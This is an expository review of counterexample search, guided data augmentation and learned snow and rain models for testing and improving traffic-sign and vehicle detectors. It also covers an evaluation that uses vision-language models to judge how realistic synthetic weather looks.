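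Halton sampling fills the gaps. For a single condition, it counts $n=1,2,3,\dots$, writes $n$ in some base $b$ with digits $d_k$, and mirrors the digits behind the point:

$$n=\sum_k d_k\,b^k\quad\longmapsto\quad h_b(n)=\sum_k d_k\,b^{-k-1}$$

In base 2 this gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on, so each new value falls into one of the larger remaining gaps. Each further condition gets its own prime base. For 14 conditions the usual bases run up to 43, and the first 40 values in the two largest bases rise together. It takes well over a thousand points to cover those two conditions evenly.

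The third sampler draws at random but requires counterexamples to lie at least 0.5 apart, using the distance

$$d(m,m')=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\mathbf{1}\big[m_i\neq m'_i\big]+\big\|m_{5:14}-m'_{5:14}\big\|.$$

The sum counts differences in the background and car models, and the second term measures differences in position and picture settings. Two pictures of the same cars in slightly different places on the same road were 0.48 apart, just under the minimum distance. Any change of background or car model adds 1, so the rule excludes only near-copies.

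Cross-entropy sampling learns from the results so far. In its general form, it draws a batch of points from a probability distribution $p(m;v)$, selects the set $E$ that comes closest to what it is looking for, and refits the distribution to them:

$$v_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_v\sum_{m\in E}\log p(m;v)$$

When the target is detector errors, later batches concentrate in regions where the detector has already failed.

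### What the counterexamples added

The detector first trained on 1,500 random images from the generator. On 750 others it reached a precision of 98.5 per cent and a recall of 98.4 per cent. Dreossi and colleagues then collected 1,500 counterexamples with each sampler, added half of them to the training set and kept the other half as a test set. A fifth test set mixed all four kinds. For comparison, they also trained a detector with standard augmentation, randomly cropping, flipping and blurring half of the original images. The table gives the average gains over the five test sets, in percentage points:

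| Training images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 4.91 | 4.46 |
| Counterexamples, uniform random | 14.43 | 14.56 |
| Counterexamples, Halton | 16.05 | 14.57 |
| Counterexamples, cross-entropy | 16.11 | 6.18 |
| Counterexamples, random with distance constraint | 14.95 | 14.26 |

Spacing the samples more evenly made little difference. Halton sampling beat uniform sampling by 1.6 points in precision and 0.01 points in recall, whereas even the simplest search for counterexamples beat standard augmentation by about 10 points on both measures.

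Cross-entropy sampling is the exception, because training on its counterexamples raised the detector's recall by 21 points on its own test set but by only 2 to 4 points on each of the others. Even on its own test set, the detector trained on uniformly sampled counterexamples had higher recall, 72 per cent against 70. Searching ever more narrowly around known failures seems to have taught the detector too little about other failures.

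Without a control, the experiment doesn't quite show that adding the model's errors is what matters, regardless of how the sampler spaces them. Standard augmentation altered scenes the detector had already seen, while the counterexamples were new scenes from the same generator that produced the test images. New scenes might have helped even if the detector had already handled them correctly. Adding 750 correctly classified images from the generator would have settled whether the errors themselves mattered, and making those images would have taken about four minutes at the uniform sampler's speed.

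The test sets also exaggerate the gains. They contain only images that the original detector got wrong, and some of those errors were due to chance in one training run. A second detector trained on the same 1,500 images would probably get some of them right without any augmentation. This inflates the gain in every row of the table, including the one for standard augmentation, so the differences between rows are more informative than the gains.

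### Reading the errors as a table

The program records each counterexample as a row in an error table. The columns hold the 14 settings along with descriptions such as the colour of the car or the direction it faces. Dreossi and colleagues use the table to explain failures to people and to direct further sampling.

For settings with an order, such as brightness, they compute the first principal component, the direction in which the counterexamples vary most. For settings without an order, they count which combinations occur most often. Among 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a white car from behind on a forest road, with the other cars facing the camera. They summarise this as the detector failing to detect white cars driving away on forest roads.

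That conclusion goes further than the count. If the generator often drew white cars on forest roads, they would appear often among the errors even if the detector handled them as well as anything else. The figure an engineer needs is the error rate under each condition $c$,

$$P(\text{error}\mid c)=\frac{\text{counterexamples with }c}{\text{all generated images with }c},$$

and computing it requires a record of the successes too, which the program throws away. The principal component has the same weakness, since a setting that the sampler varies widely will also vary widely among the errors. Dreossi and colleagues are themselves inconsistent about how to read it. In one place they take a small value to mean that the detector is sensitive to a setting, and in another they take a large value to mean the same.

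The table was still useful for finding errors. After narrowing the sampler to the suspicious regions, the program found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for uniform random sampling, 96 for random sampling with the distance constraint and 287 for Halton. That is more than three times as many as either form of random sampling, but only about 15 per cent more than Halton.

Retraining with 250 images chosen using the error table gave a precision of 76.6 per cent and a recall of 88.1 per cent on the mixed test set, compared with 77.0 and 88.2 for 750 counterexamples from uniform sampling. Dreossi and colleagues credit the error table with reaching similar accuracy from a third of the images. But in another of their experiments, about 255 counterexamples from uniform sampling worked slightly better than 750, so 250 may be enough regardless of how they are found.

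### Each round costs more

An engineer can repeat the search on the retrained model, as Dreossi and colleagues did with uniform sampling. Finding the counterexamples took them about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. If a model fails on a share $p$ of the images, a random search needs $1/p$ tries on average to find one failure, so halving the error rate doubles that number.

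They suggest treating this growing difficulty as an informal measure of confidence in the model. Precision on the original test set rose from 98.5 to as much as 99.7 per cent, but the remaining errors were more severe. The original detector had a precision of 70 per cent on its own counterexamples, while the best detector of the second round had only 53 per cent on the new ones. Earlier gains could also disappear. Precision on the first set of counterexamples reached 86 per cent after the second round but fell to between 71 and 84 per cent in the third, depending on how many new images the team added. A team that works in rounds should therefore keep every set of counterexamples and test on all of them.

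Any confidence gained this way covers only the 14 settings. The generator has no rain, fog, glare or dirty lens, so even a month-long search that found no errors would not show how the model performs in those conditions.

More elaborate samplers also take longer. Finding one counterexample took 30 seconds with uniform sampling, 55 with the distance constraint and 92 with Halton. The last figure is puzzling, because Halton needed only about a third as many tries and its points take almost no time to compute. As with covering plans, the choice of sampler matters most when each image takes a lot of computation to make, for instance with a driving simulator or a large generative model.

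### Early tests on traffic signs

Predictive augmentation, a method from 2018, applies the idea to road signs but searches for conditions instead of single images. Its developers first test a trained network offline to find the levels of each difficulty at which it fails, then augment the training set with only those levels. They used two training sets and five groups of generated test images, from simple to extreme, and overall accuracy improved by about 5 to 20 per cent. Comparing this network with one trained on equally many images at random levels would separate the benefit of choosing the levels from that of extra variety.

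Gao and Han (2019), in *Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria*, did include random control groups. They trained three small networks on the German sign photographs and searched for images on which the networks disagreed. Disagreement is a handy signal because at least one of the networks must be wrong, whatever the correct label is. For a sign of class $c$, the search changes the image $x$ so as to increase

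$$\sum_{i\neq j}F_i(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2f_n(x),$$

where $F_i(x)[c]$ is network $i$'s confidence in class $c$. The first two terms push network $j$ away from the others. The third activates an internal unit $n$ that has so far stayed quiet, in the hope of reaching untested parts of the network. The permitted changes were a rectangle or a scattering of black or white dots, similar to stickers on a sign.

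The networks correctly classified 23.8, 58.6 and 57.1 per cent of the images made from 1,000 photographs. After retraining with those images, they reached 85.5, 90.0 and 90.4 per cent. Gao and Han report these gains of 62, 31 and 33 percentage points as improvements of 259.2, 53.6 and 58.3 per cent relative to the starting accuracy. Control networks given the same number of extra images, either unaltered photographs from the test set or randomly transformed ones from the training set, improved only slightly.

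Two features of the design weaken this result. Gao and Han don't describe a separate set of generated images for the final test, so the retrained networks may have been trained on the test images and memorised them. The random transformations also contained no dots or rectangles, as they acknowledge, so the comparison can't show whether the benefit came from the search or just from including occlusion. A better control would have placed the same dots at random.

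A stronger test followed in 2020. Gao, Saha and colleagues, in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, built a tool named Sensei that searches for the worst variant of each image while the classifier is still training. The aim is to solve

$$\min_\theta\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\rho\in S}\ell\big(f_\theta(\phi_\rho(x_i)),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\rho$ lists the strengths of the transformations, such as a rotation of 10 degrees and a shift of two pixels, and $S$ contains the allowed strengths. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Sensei uses a genetic algorithm. It keeps a small population of settings for each image. In every pass through the training set, it makes new settings by combining two old ones, for example the rotation of one with the shift of the other, or by changing one value at random. The classifier then trains on the variant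 with the highest loss, and the population carries over to the next pass.

Gao and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods that use the same transformations. One draws a single random variant per image, and the other draws ten and trains on the worst. All three train on one variant per image in each pass, so they differ only in how they select it. This comparison is close to the control that the car experiment lacked.

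The test is strict, because a sign counts as correct only if the classifier gets every altered version of it right. These are averages over four networks for German traffic signs:

| Training | Rotation, shift and shear | Also zoom, brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| One random variant | 73.3% | 43.0% |
| Worst of ten random variants | 84.0% | 59.0% |
| Sensei | 88.2% | 65.0% |

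With all six transformations, taking the worst of ten scores 16 points higher than random augmentation, and the genetic search adds another 6. Choosing hard variants evidently helps, and even a crude way of choosing them gives most of the benefit. The pattern held for all 15 classifiers in the study. Accuracy on unaltered signs also rose slightly, from 96.7 to 97.4 per cent with Sensei trained on three transformations.

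The measure favours methods that train on worst cases, since a single failure spoils a sign's score, and the test used the same kinds of transformation as training. The transformations were also mild. Brightness varied by at most 32 steps out of 255, much less than the change from daylight to dusk, and the test did not include weather effects. The search made training take 5.6 times as long as ordinary training on one traffic sign network. A faster version, which skips images that the classifier already handles securely, reduced this to about 3 times but lowered accuracy by roughly one point.

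Gao and colleagues also tried the car experiment's approach of collecting errors after training has finished and then retraining. On the sign networks this reached 78.3 per cent, 10 points less than searching throughout training. The retrained networks got only five extra passes through the data, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. But a list of errors also goes out of date as soon as the network starts to learn from it.

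### Newer tests on real photographs

These early studies used networks that are now old, and none tested on photographs of real difficult conditions. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) came closer by testing a segmentation network on ordinary real photographs and including the controls the earlier studies lacked. A simulator produces a street scene from a chosen car position and orientation, and a generative model trained on the Cityscapes photographs turns it into a realistic picture. A genetic search then looks for scenes that the network segments badly and that differ from those already found.

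They retrained the network on real photographs plus up to 900 generated ones and tested it on other real photographs. They ran the same experiment with images from Mars rovers. The scores measure how well the predicted and true areas overlap, for cars in the city and for all classes on Mars, and 1 is perfect:

| Training | City, median | Mars, median |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.82 | 0.44 |
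| Longer training on the same photographs | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| With random generated images | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| With images from a search for errors only | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| With images from a search for errors and variety | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Searching for errors alone was barely better than generating scenes at random, which is a reason for caution about the large gains in the car experiment. Most of the improvement came from searching for both errors and variety. This combined search also helped most where the network performed worst. With every other training set, the network missed the cars completely in at least 5 per cent of the city photographs. With the training set from the combined search, its score at the 5th percentile was 0.34.

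The two experiments measured variety differently, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that spacing hardly matters. Dreossi and colleagues spaced their samples by the generator's settings. Attaoui and colleagues compared the features a neural network extracted from the finished images, which reflect the objects in them. When they compared pixels instead, the score fell back to 0.85, the same as for random images. Two photographs of a stop sign can have quite different brightness settings and still have the same effect on a classifier's training.

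Two studies from 2025 tested the idea on classifiers. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, trained classifiers entirely on generated images and tested them on real ones. Whenever accuracy stopped improving, they generated new images that made the current classifier uncertain. Their measure of uncertainty is the entropy

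$$H=-\sum_y f_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log f_\theta(y\mid x),$$

which is highest when the classifier considers all classes equally likely. The generator builds an image by removing noise in small steps, and at each step the program nudges it towards higher entropy.

A classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes did better when trained on 640,000 guided images than on 13 million unguided ones. Guided images beat unguided ones from the same generator at every training-set size tested, which is good evidence that the selection itself helps. A guided image takes 1.82 times as long to generate, but this is still about five times faster than generating a large surplus and keeping the hardest images. Longer training with 9.1 million guided images reached 55.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.6 per cent for a classifier trained on real photographs, so guided images are not a substitute for real ones.

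Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also confirmed that difficulty changes during training. Earlier on, the classifier had made fewer errors on the images that it got wrong when the program added them. The hard images of school buses had unusual colours at first, and unusual shapes and viewpoints later.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, select photographs, rather than conditions, for augmentation. After a few passes through the training set, they split the images into two groups by the network's outputs and take the group with the higher loss, usually 30 to 40 per cent of the total. A generative model produces close variants of these images by adding noise and then removing it. Augmenting only this group worked better than augmenting everything and raised accuracy by up to 2.8 per cent.

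They also explain why repeating the hard images works badly. Their simplified model treats each image as a useful feature plus some noise. Five copies of one photograph repeat both, so the network learns the noise along with the feature, whereas five variants repeat only the feature. This may partly explain why adding isolated uncovered digits hurt in the experiment by Cody and colleagues. It also suggests that a team training a sign classifier could make several variants of each hard photograph, each with a different drawing of rain or dirt.

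Both studies used images of everyday objects, so neither shows whether the gains extend to signs in bad weather. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a method for finding a different weakness. It generates images to reveal when a classifier relies on a misleading clue. For example, a sign classifier might recognise a particular pole instead of the sign.

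### When the search finds the generator's mistakes

A search for errors will also find images that are themselves faulty, such as a "stop" image in which thick snow has erased the sign. Suppose a share $q$ of the generated images is faulty, and the model fails on a share $e_f$ of the faulty images and $e_s$ of the sound ones. The share of faulty images among the counterexamples is then

$$\frac{q\,e_f}{q\,e_f+(1-q)\,e_s}.$$

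If 1 per cent of the generated images are faulty, and the model fails on 90 per cent of those but only 1 per cent of the sound ones, 48 per cent of the counterexamples are faulty. With random augmentation, only 1 per cent of the added images would be faulty. As the model improves, generator faults account for a larger share of its apparent errors. If it fails on just 0.2 per cent of the sound images, the share rises to 82 per cent.

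Attaoui and colleagues saw this happen with TACTIC, an earlier method that changes the weather in real street photographs. The segmentation network's median score for cars was 0.8 or higher on TACTIC's sunny and night pictures, but 0.1 on its rainy and snowy daytime pictures. These daytime pictures were unrealistic and showed no visible cars, although the labels still marked where the cars should be. Retraining with TACTIC's images gave a score of 0.84, no better than longer training without them.

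This risk varies by condition. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) sorted failed images by what was wrong with them. The scene's content had been altered in 28 per cent of the failures for snow, 19 per cent for night, 14 per cent for rain and 10 per cent for fog. Most of the rest only looked artificial. Such images can also mislead a search, because a model may fail on them for reasons that never arise on a road. Siedel and colleagues note that generated images are less useful for training because they look different from the originals, and that the leading models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robustness, used only rule-based augmentation.

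Limiting the search helps. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues found that guiding the generator more strongly towards uncertainty raised accuracy up to a point and then lowered it, probably because the most uncertain images included harmful outliers. Prompts can also discourage bad images. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) describes a search for failures of vehicle detectors in which the generator receives a description of the wanted scene, such as fog or a glaring sun, and a list of things to avoid, such as cartoons and low resolution. This makes faulty images less likely, but the search will still favour any that remain.

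Attaoui and colleagues filter their images by comparing each realistic image with the plain simulator image of the same scene. If the network does better on the plain image, they assume the generative model has spoiled the scene and discard the realistic one. This is sensible when both images should show the same conditions, but it would not work for added weather. A sign is harder to read in fog than in clear air, so the filter would remove the images the team needs.

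So for weather, someone has to look at the counterexamples. The uniform sampler in the car experiment took 30 seconds to find each one, or more than six hours to find 750. A person who spends five seconds on each can check them all in about an hour.

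## Learned snow and rain: random draws against worst cases

On German traffic signs, Gao and colleagues gained 16 percentage points by training on the worst of ten random variants of each image instead of a single random one. They varied only simple properties, such as rotation and brightness. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with snow and rain added by a generative model. In most of its tests, random draws did about as well as the search for the worst case.

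### Learning snow from unpaired pictures

The generative model, called a variation model and written $G(x,z)$, takes a clear picture $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$, and returns a picture of the same sign in bad weather. Changing $z$ changes the weather, for example from a dusting of snow to a blizzard. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) proposed this approach in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* for conditions that are hard to write as a formula.

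The variation model learns from two sets of pictures, one clear and one snowy. Nobody has to label them, and the two sets need not show the same signs. An encoder splits each picture into a content code, for what the picture shows, and a style code, for things like weather and light. A decoder rebuilds a picture from the two codes. To add snow, the program keeps the content code of a clear picture and gives the snow decoder a new style $z$:

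$$G(x,z)=\mathrm{Dec}_{\text{snow}}\big(\mathrm{content}(x),\,z\big)$$

Training penalizes the networks if the rebuilt picture differs from the original, or if encoding a generated picture gives different codes from those used to generate it. Another network learns to distinguish generated snowy pictures from those in the collection, while the decoder learns to produce pictures that this network cannot tell apart from the collection's. The content code is supposed to preserve the sign, but without labels the procedure cannot check that the sign is still legible.

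The quality of the variation model affects the classifier's accuracy. Robey and colleagues saved a variation model at eight points during its training and used each version to train a classifier of house numbers. After 10 training steps, the variation model produced only noise, and the classifier trained with it was about as accurate as one trained without augmentation. Classifier accuracy rose as the variation model improved over 4,000 steps.

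### One draw, ten draws or a gradient

The objective has the same form as the one Gao and colleagues used, but the worst case is now the worst weather the variation model can produce:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{z\in\mathcal{Z}_\rho}\ell\big(f_\theta(G(x,z)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The set $\mathcal{Z}_\rho$ contains the permitted values of $z$, and the severity $\rho$ limits how much they can change the picture. The exact maximum is again infeasible to compute, so Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compare three approximations.

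Model-based data augmentation (MDA) makes no attempt to find the maximum and draws one $z$ at random for each image. Model-based robust training (MRT) draws $k$ values and trains on the one with the highest loss. Model-based adversarial training (MAT) starts from one value and changes it in $T$ small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$z\leftarrow\Pi\big[z+\alpha\,\nabla_z\,\ell\big(f_\theta(G(x,z)),\,y\big)\big]$$

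Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves $z$ back into the permitted set whenever a step takes it outside. Two hybrid methods also use this search, one starting from a random draw and the other from the worst of $k$ draws. In every case, the classifier trains on the clear image and its altered copy together.

With $k=T=10$, MDA runs the variation model once per batch and MRT runs it ten times. MAT also makes ten passes, but calculates gradients through both the variation model and the classifier each time. The measured training times followed the same order, with MDA the fastest and MAT the slowest. Even MDA took longer than ten steps of a gradient search on the pixels, which uses no variation model, so generating the weather was slow compared with running this small classifier. MDA's random draws also don't depend on the classifier, so a team could generate the images once and reuse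 them, whereas MRT and MAT have to search again whenever the classifier changes.

### Belgian signs with added weather

The images come from *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), a public dataset for testing sign classifiers in difficult conditions. It has over two million pictures of 14 types of sign, cut from video filmed in Belgium and from scenes built in a game engine. Temel and colleagues used visual-effects software to add snow, rain and ten other conditions to the videos, each at five severities. Even at severity 1, the raindrops hide much of the sign.

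Temel and colleagues' own augmentation experiments show why it matters that each altered image is new. When they simulated conditions on 20 training photographs of each sign type and added the results to the training set, average accuracy fell by 0.45 per cent. Adding 220 different game-engine pictures of each type, also with simulated conditions, raised accuracy on average by 2.8 per cent in rain and 2.4 per cent in snow across seven simple classifiers. Random flips, a standard generic augmentation, reduced accuracy by 6.8 per cent, which they attribute mainly to the asymmetry of traffic signs.

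Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained on 19,610 clear images, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and tested on 3,334 images at each severity of snow and rain. They trained every classifier five times and averaged the results. These are the accuracies at severity 5, with the three model-based methods also trained at severity 5:

| Training | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | below 70% | 57.9% |
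| Worst-case pixel noise | below 70% | 54.0% |
| AugMix | about 55% | 29.7% |
| MDA | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| MRT | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| MAT | 75.8% | 62.8% |

In snow, the three model-based methods are practically tied. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between MDA and MAT runs from −1.3 to 1.9 points, so a large advantage for either is unlikely. In rain, MAT leads MDA by 3.6 points. The hybrids required at least as much computation as MAT and did not improve on it at severity 5. In rain, starting from the worst of ten draws gave 60.1 per cent.

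Worst-case pixel noise also comes from a gradient search, but the search can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. In rain, augmenting with this noise did worse than no augmentation, while augmenting with a single random draw from the rain model did slightly better. Choosing the right kind of variation therefore mattered more here than searching for the worst case.

The AugMix result needs more caution. In rain, the classifier trained with AugMix was about half as accurate as the one trained ordinarily. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left out AugMix's usual penalty for inconsistent answers, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because AugMix cut errors by about half even without the penalty in its original tests on CIFAR-10, whose images are also 32 × 32 pixels. The classifier here has only two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and may be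 too small to benefit from such varied images. In *Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift*, an earlier study of brightness and contrast, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres found that AugMix's accuracy was competitive with that of the model-based methods or better.

Robey and colleagues also report that AugMix scored about 1 per cent or less on snow, contrast and brightness in their test with 50 ImageNet classes. Guessing would score 2 per cent, which suggests a fault in the set-up. On fog, AugMix beat MDA by 29.1 to 24.6 per cent. These experiments are therefore poor evidence that augmenting with learned weather works better than broad random augmentation, though the comparison with ordinary training is more reliable.

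### Milder rain makes better training

In rain, the severity used in training affected accuracy more than the choice between random draws (MDA) and gradient search (MAT). When Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained at severity 2 instead of 5, accuracy in severity 5 rain rose from 59.2 to 66.1 per cent for MDA and from 62.8 to 70.2 per cent for MAT. The lower severity thus added about 7 points to either method, while switching from MDA to MAT added about 4. It also raised MDA's gain over ordinary training from 1.3 to 8.2 points.

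This is probably because heavy rain hides so much of the sign that its label can no longer be determined from the image, though nobody tested this. Snow showed the opposite pattern. Training at severity 5 improved MRT and one of the hybrids by 2 to 3 points in severity 5 snow. A team therefore has to tune the training severity separately for each condition.

Robey and colleagues had already found that training with images of mild weather can prepare a classifier for severe weather, which is useful because light snow is much easier to photograph than a blizzard. They built variation models from clear images and images at severity 2, and used them to train classifiers with MRT. At severity 5, these classifiers reached 70.7 per cent accuracy in snow and 74.8 per cent in rain. Classifiers trained directly on clear images and labelled images at severity 2 reached 60.9 and 66.9 per cent.

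At severity 2, MAT is 4.1 points more accurate than MDA in rain, a statistically significant difference ($p=0.016$). If the methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise in about 1.6 per cent of such experiments. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues nevertheless conclude that MDA needs less computation without a statistically significant loss of performance. Their tests support this for accuracy in snow and for calibration, but not for accuracy in rain. However, they ran four tests, and a strict correction for that would require $p$ to be below 0.0125, so MAT's advantage in rain is likely but not certain.

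They also ranked all methods on accuracy and calibration across every severity and averaged the reciprocals of the ranks, so that first place counts 1, second place 1/2 and so on. MAT trained at severity 5 came first with 0.506, and MDA was not in the top five. This score favors first place however small the margin, so a method that always finished a tenth of a point behind the winner could rank poorly and still be the sensible choice.

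### Confidence in the rain

Expected calibration error measures how far a classifier's confidence differs from its accuracy. The program sorts the answers into groups $b$ by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. If the classifier is on average 90 per cent confident in a group of answers but gets only 70 per cent of them right, that group has a gap of 20 percentage points.

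In severity 5 snow, the calibration error was about 20 per cent for the model-based methods, compared with 30 per cent or more for the others. In severity 5 rain, it was 20 to 22 per cent for the model-based methods trained at severity 5, more than 30 per cent for ordinary training and 54.6 per cent for AugMix. MDA and MAT did not differ significantly in snow or rain. Training at severity 2 helped slightly in mild conditions, reducing MAT's error in severity 2 snow from 4.1 to 3.6 per cent.

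Most of this improvement probably comes from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. If a classifier is overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On this assumption, average confidence in severity 5 rain is $62.8+20.6=83.4$ per cent for MAT and $29.7+54.6=84.3$ per cent for AugMix, although MAT is right about twice as often. With either classifier, a car that slows down when confidence falls below 80 per cent would often not slow down.

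### Why the search adds so little

Gao and colleagues used a strict measure that favours training on worst cases. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues measured average accuracy on a fixed set of snowy and rainy images, which depends more on covering typical weather. The near tie between random draws and searches applies only to this average. A safety engineer may care about both measures, because a classifier that reads a sign in most rain can still cause a crash if it misses the sign in one particular pattern of drops.

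The way MRT selects its images may also weaken it. In the version by Robey and colleagues, the program draws a $z$ for every image in a batch of 64, adds up the losses, repeats this ten times, and keeps the draw with the highest total. Easy and hard images largely cancel out in that total. If the losses vary independently and follow a normal distribution, picking the worst of ten draws for each image would raise the average loss by about 1.5 standard deviations, but picking the worst of ten for the whole batch raises it by only about 0.2. In that case, MRT trains on images that are barely harder than random ones. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues describe drawing $k$ values per example, so this may not apply to their version.

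More searching did not reliably help either. On images of house numbers with changed brightness, Robey and colleagues increased $k$ from 1 to 10, and MRT's accuracy rose only from 81.2 to 82.6 per cent. MAT's accuracy fell from 81.9 per cent with one gradient step to 75.7 per cent with ten. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) suggests that gradient search stays close to its starting point, while random draws cover the whole range of conditions.

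### Dark and bright photographs of German signs

The snow and rain in these tests are artificial, but Robey and colleagues also tested changes in light on real photographs. They classed pictures in GTSRB, the German traffic sign collection, as dark if their average pixel value was below 40 on the scale from 0 to 255, and as bright if it was above 170. They trained the variation model on unlabelled pictures of both kinds and the classifier on labelled dark pictures, then tested the classifier on bright ones.

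Robey reports another version of the experiment, limited to the ten largest classes. The two versions agree that modelling the light helps, but not on which method is best:

| Training | 2020 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Dark photographs only | 40.3% | 65.0% |
| MDA | 48.3% | 82.0% |
| MRT | 50.4% | 79.1% |
| MAT | 64.8% | 74.8% |

MAT leads MDA by 16.5 points in one version and trails it by 7.2 in the other. In the 2020 experiments, MAT also came last of the three when the contrast changed instead of the brightness, with 55.1 per cent against 69.4 for MDA. A team that can try only one method has good reason to start with random draws, which take little compute and beat ordinary training in all of these tests.

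Robey and colleagues describe the dark pictures as night and the bright ones as day, but all of GTSRB comes from daytime video. The experiment also tests brightening, which is less useful than darkening because sign classifiers usually have plenty of bright training pictures and too few dark ones. Robey and colleagues also tried darkening, which they learned from GTSRB images and applied to CURE-TSR. Accuracy on artificially darkened signs rose from 47.6 per cent to 72.4 with MDA and 67.8 with MAT. A simpler preprocessing step that evens out the brightness of every image might have achieved much of this gain. Because of such a step, the classifiers that Temel and colleagues tested lost at most a few per cent under the same darkening.

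### Borrowing weather from another collection

Training a variation model requires example images of the weather, which teams often lack. A team can instead use a model trained on other pictures, as in the darkening experiment, but the benefit may be smaller. Robey and colleagues tested this with snow on CURE-TSR, where training on clear images alone gave 52.0 per cent accuracy. MDA reached 74.5 per cent with a snow model trained on CURE-TSR's snow. With a model trained on the artificial snow in ImageNet-C, it reached 62.2 per cent, less than half the gain.

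The larger gain comes from training on imitations of the same visual effect that appears in the test. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested on weather from the same source their variation model had to imitate, so their 76 per cent in snow probably overstates how well the classifier would perform on snow from other sources. They acknowledge that their results cover one dataset, two kinds of weather and one small network.

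Teams can also chain two variation models to produce combinations for which they have no examples, such as snow in bright light. This raised accuracy from 53.3 to 58.3 per cent on ImageNet photographs that were both brighter and snowy, and from 8.4 to 23.2 per cent on those with low contrast and fog. More than three quarters of the pictures with low contrast and fog were still misclassified.

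## How realistic synthetic weather looks

A variation model can only imitate snow or rain that someone has already photographed or simulated. General-purpose image editors don't need those examples. An engineer gives them a clear photograph and asks in words for a rainy day. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Damian Ruck and colleagues at Advai, a London company, tested how convincing the results look. They took 40 clear-day road photographs from ACDC and used six programs to make fog, rain, snow and night versions of each, 960 pictures in total.

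Two of the programs, imgaug and albumentations, are common rule-based libraries that imitate bad conditions with simple operations, such as adding noise for rain or snow and lowering brightness for fog. The other four are generative editors: GPT-Image-1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Qwen Image Edit Plus from Alibaba and Flux Kontext from Black Forest Labs. All four received the same instructions to add the new condition and keep the rest of the picture identical to the original.

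### A jury of three models

The judges were three vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge compared the altered picture with the original. To accept it, the judge had to find that the weather looked real and that the rest of the scene was unchanged, apart from anything the weather would naturally hide. Ruck and colleagues asked for a yes or no because language models tend to bunch their marks around a few values when they score on a scale. The judges also assessed 40 real photographs of each condition. These are the acceptance rates over all three judges, in per cent:

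| Pictures | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 97.5 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 94.8 |
| Gemini | 92.4 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 95.8 | 90.2 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 91.6 | 81.7 | 85.8 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| Flux | 73.9 | 66 | 92.5 | 17.6 | 62.6 |
| imgaug | 61.7 | 19 | 8 | 15.8 | 26.3 |
| albumentations | 64.2 | 17 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 24.2 |
| Real photographs | 99.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 100 | 96.0 |

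(The whole numbers are calculated from the averages and the counts of rejections.)

The best editor's acceptance rate was 3.6 times that of the better rule-based library. The libraries did moderately well only on fog, where lower contrast and a little haze produce much of the effect. On night scenes, Flux scored hardly better than the libraries because it made many images so dark that almost nothing was visible.

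Qwen's rain scored the same as real rain, and its snow beat real snow by only one vote out of 120. The comparison is uneven, because real photographs only had to show the condition convincingly, and some may show light rain or thin snow that a judge could easily miss. Ruck and colleagues suspect that the editors produce more pronounced weather, which would raise their scores. The instructions for night images specified twilight with objects clearly visible, so a high score there is little evidence that the editors can realistically depict an unlit country road.

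### One strict judge and two lenient ones

Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of pictures on which two models agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given each model's rate of yes answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On the altered pictures, it was 0.69 for Claude and GPT-4o, 0.45 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.37 for Claude and Gemini. Overall, agreement was only moderate.

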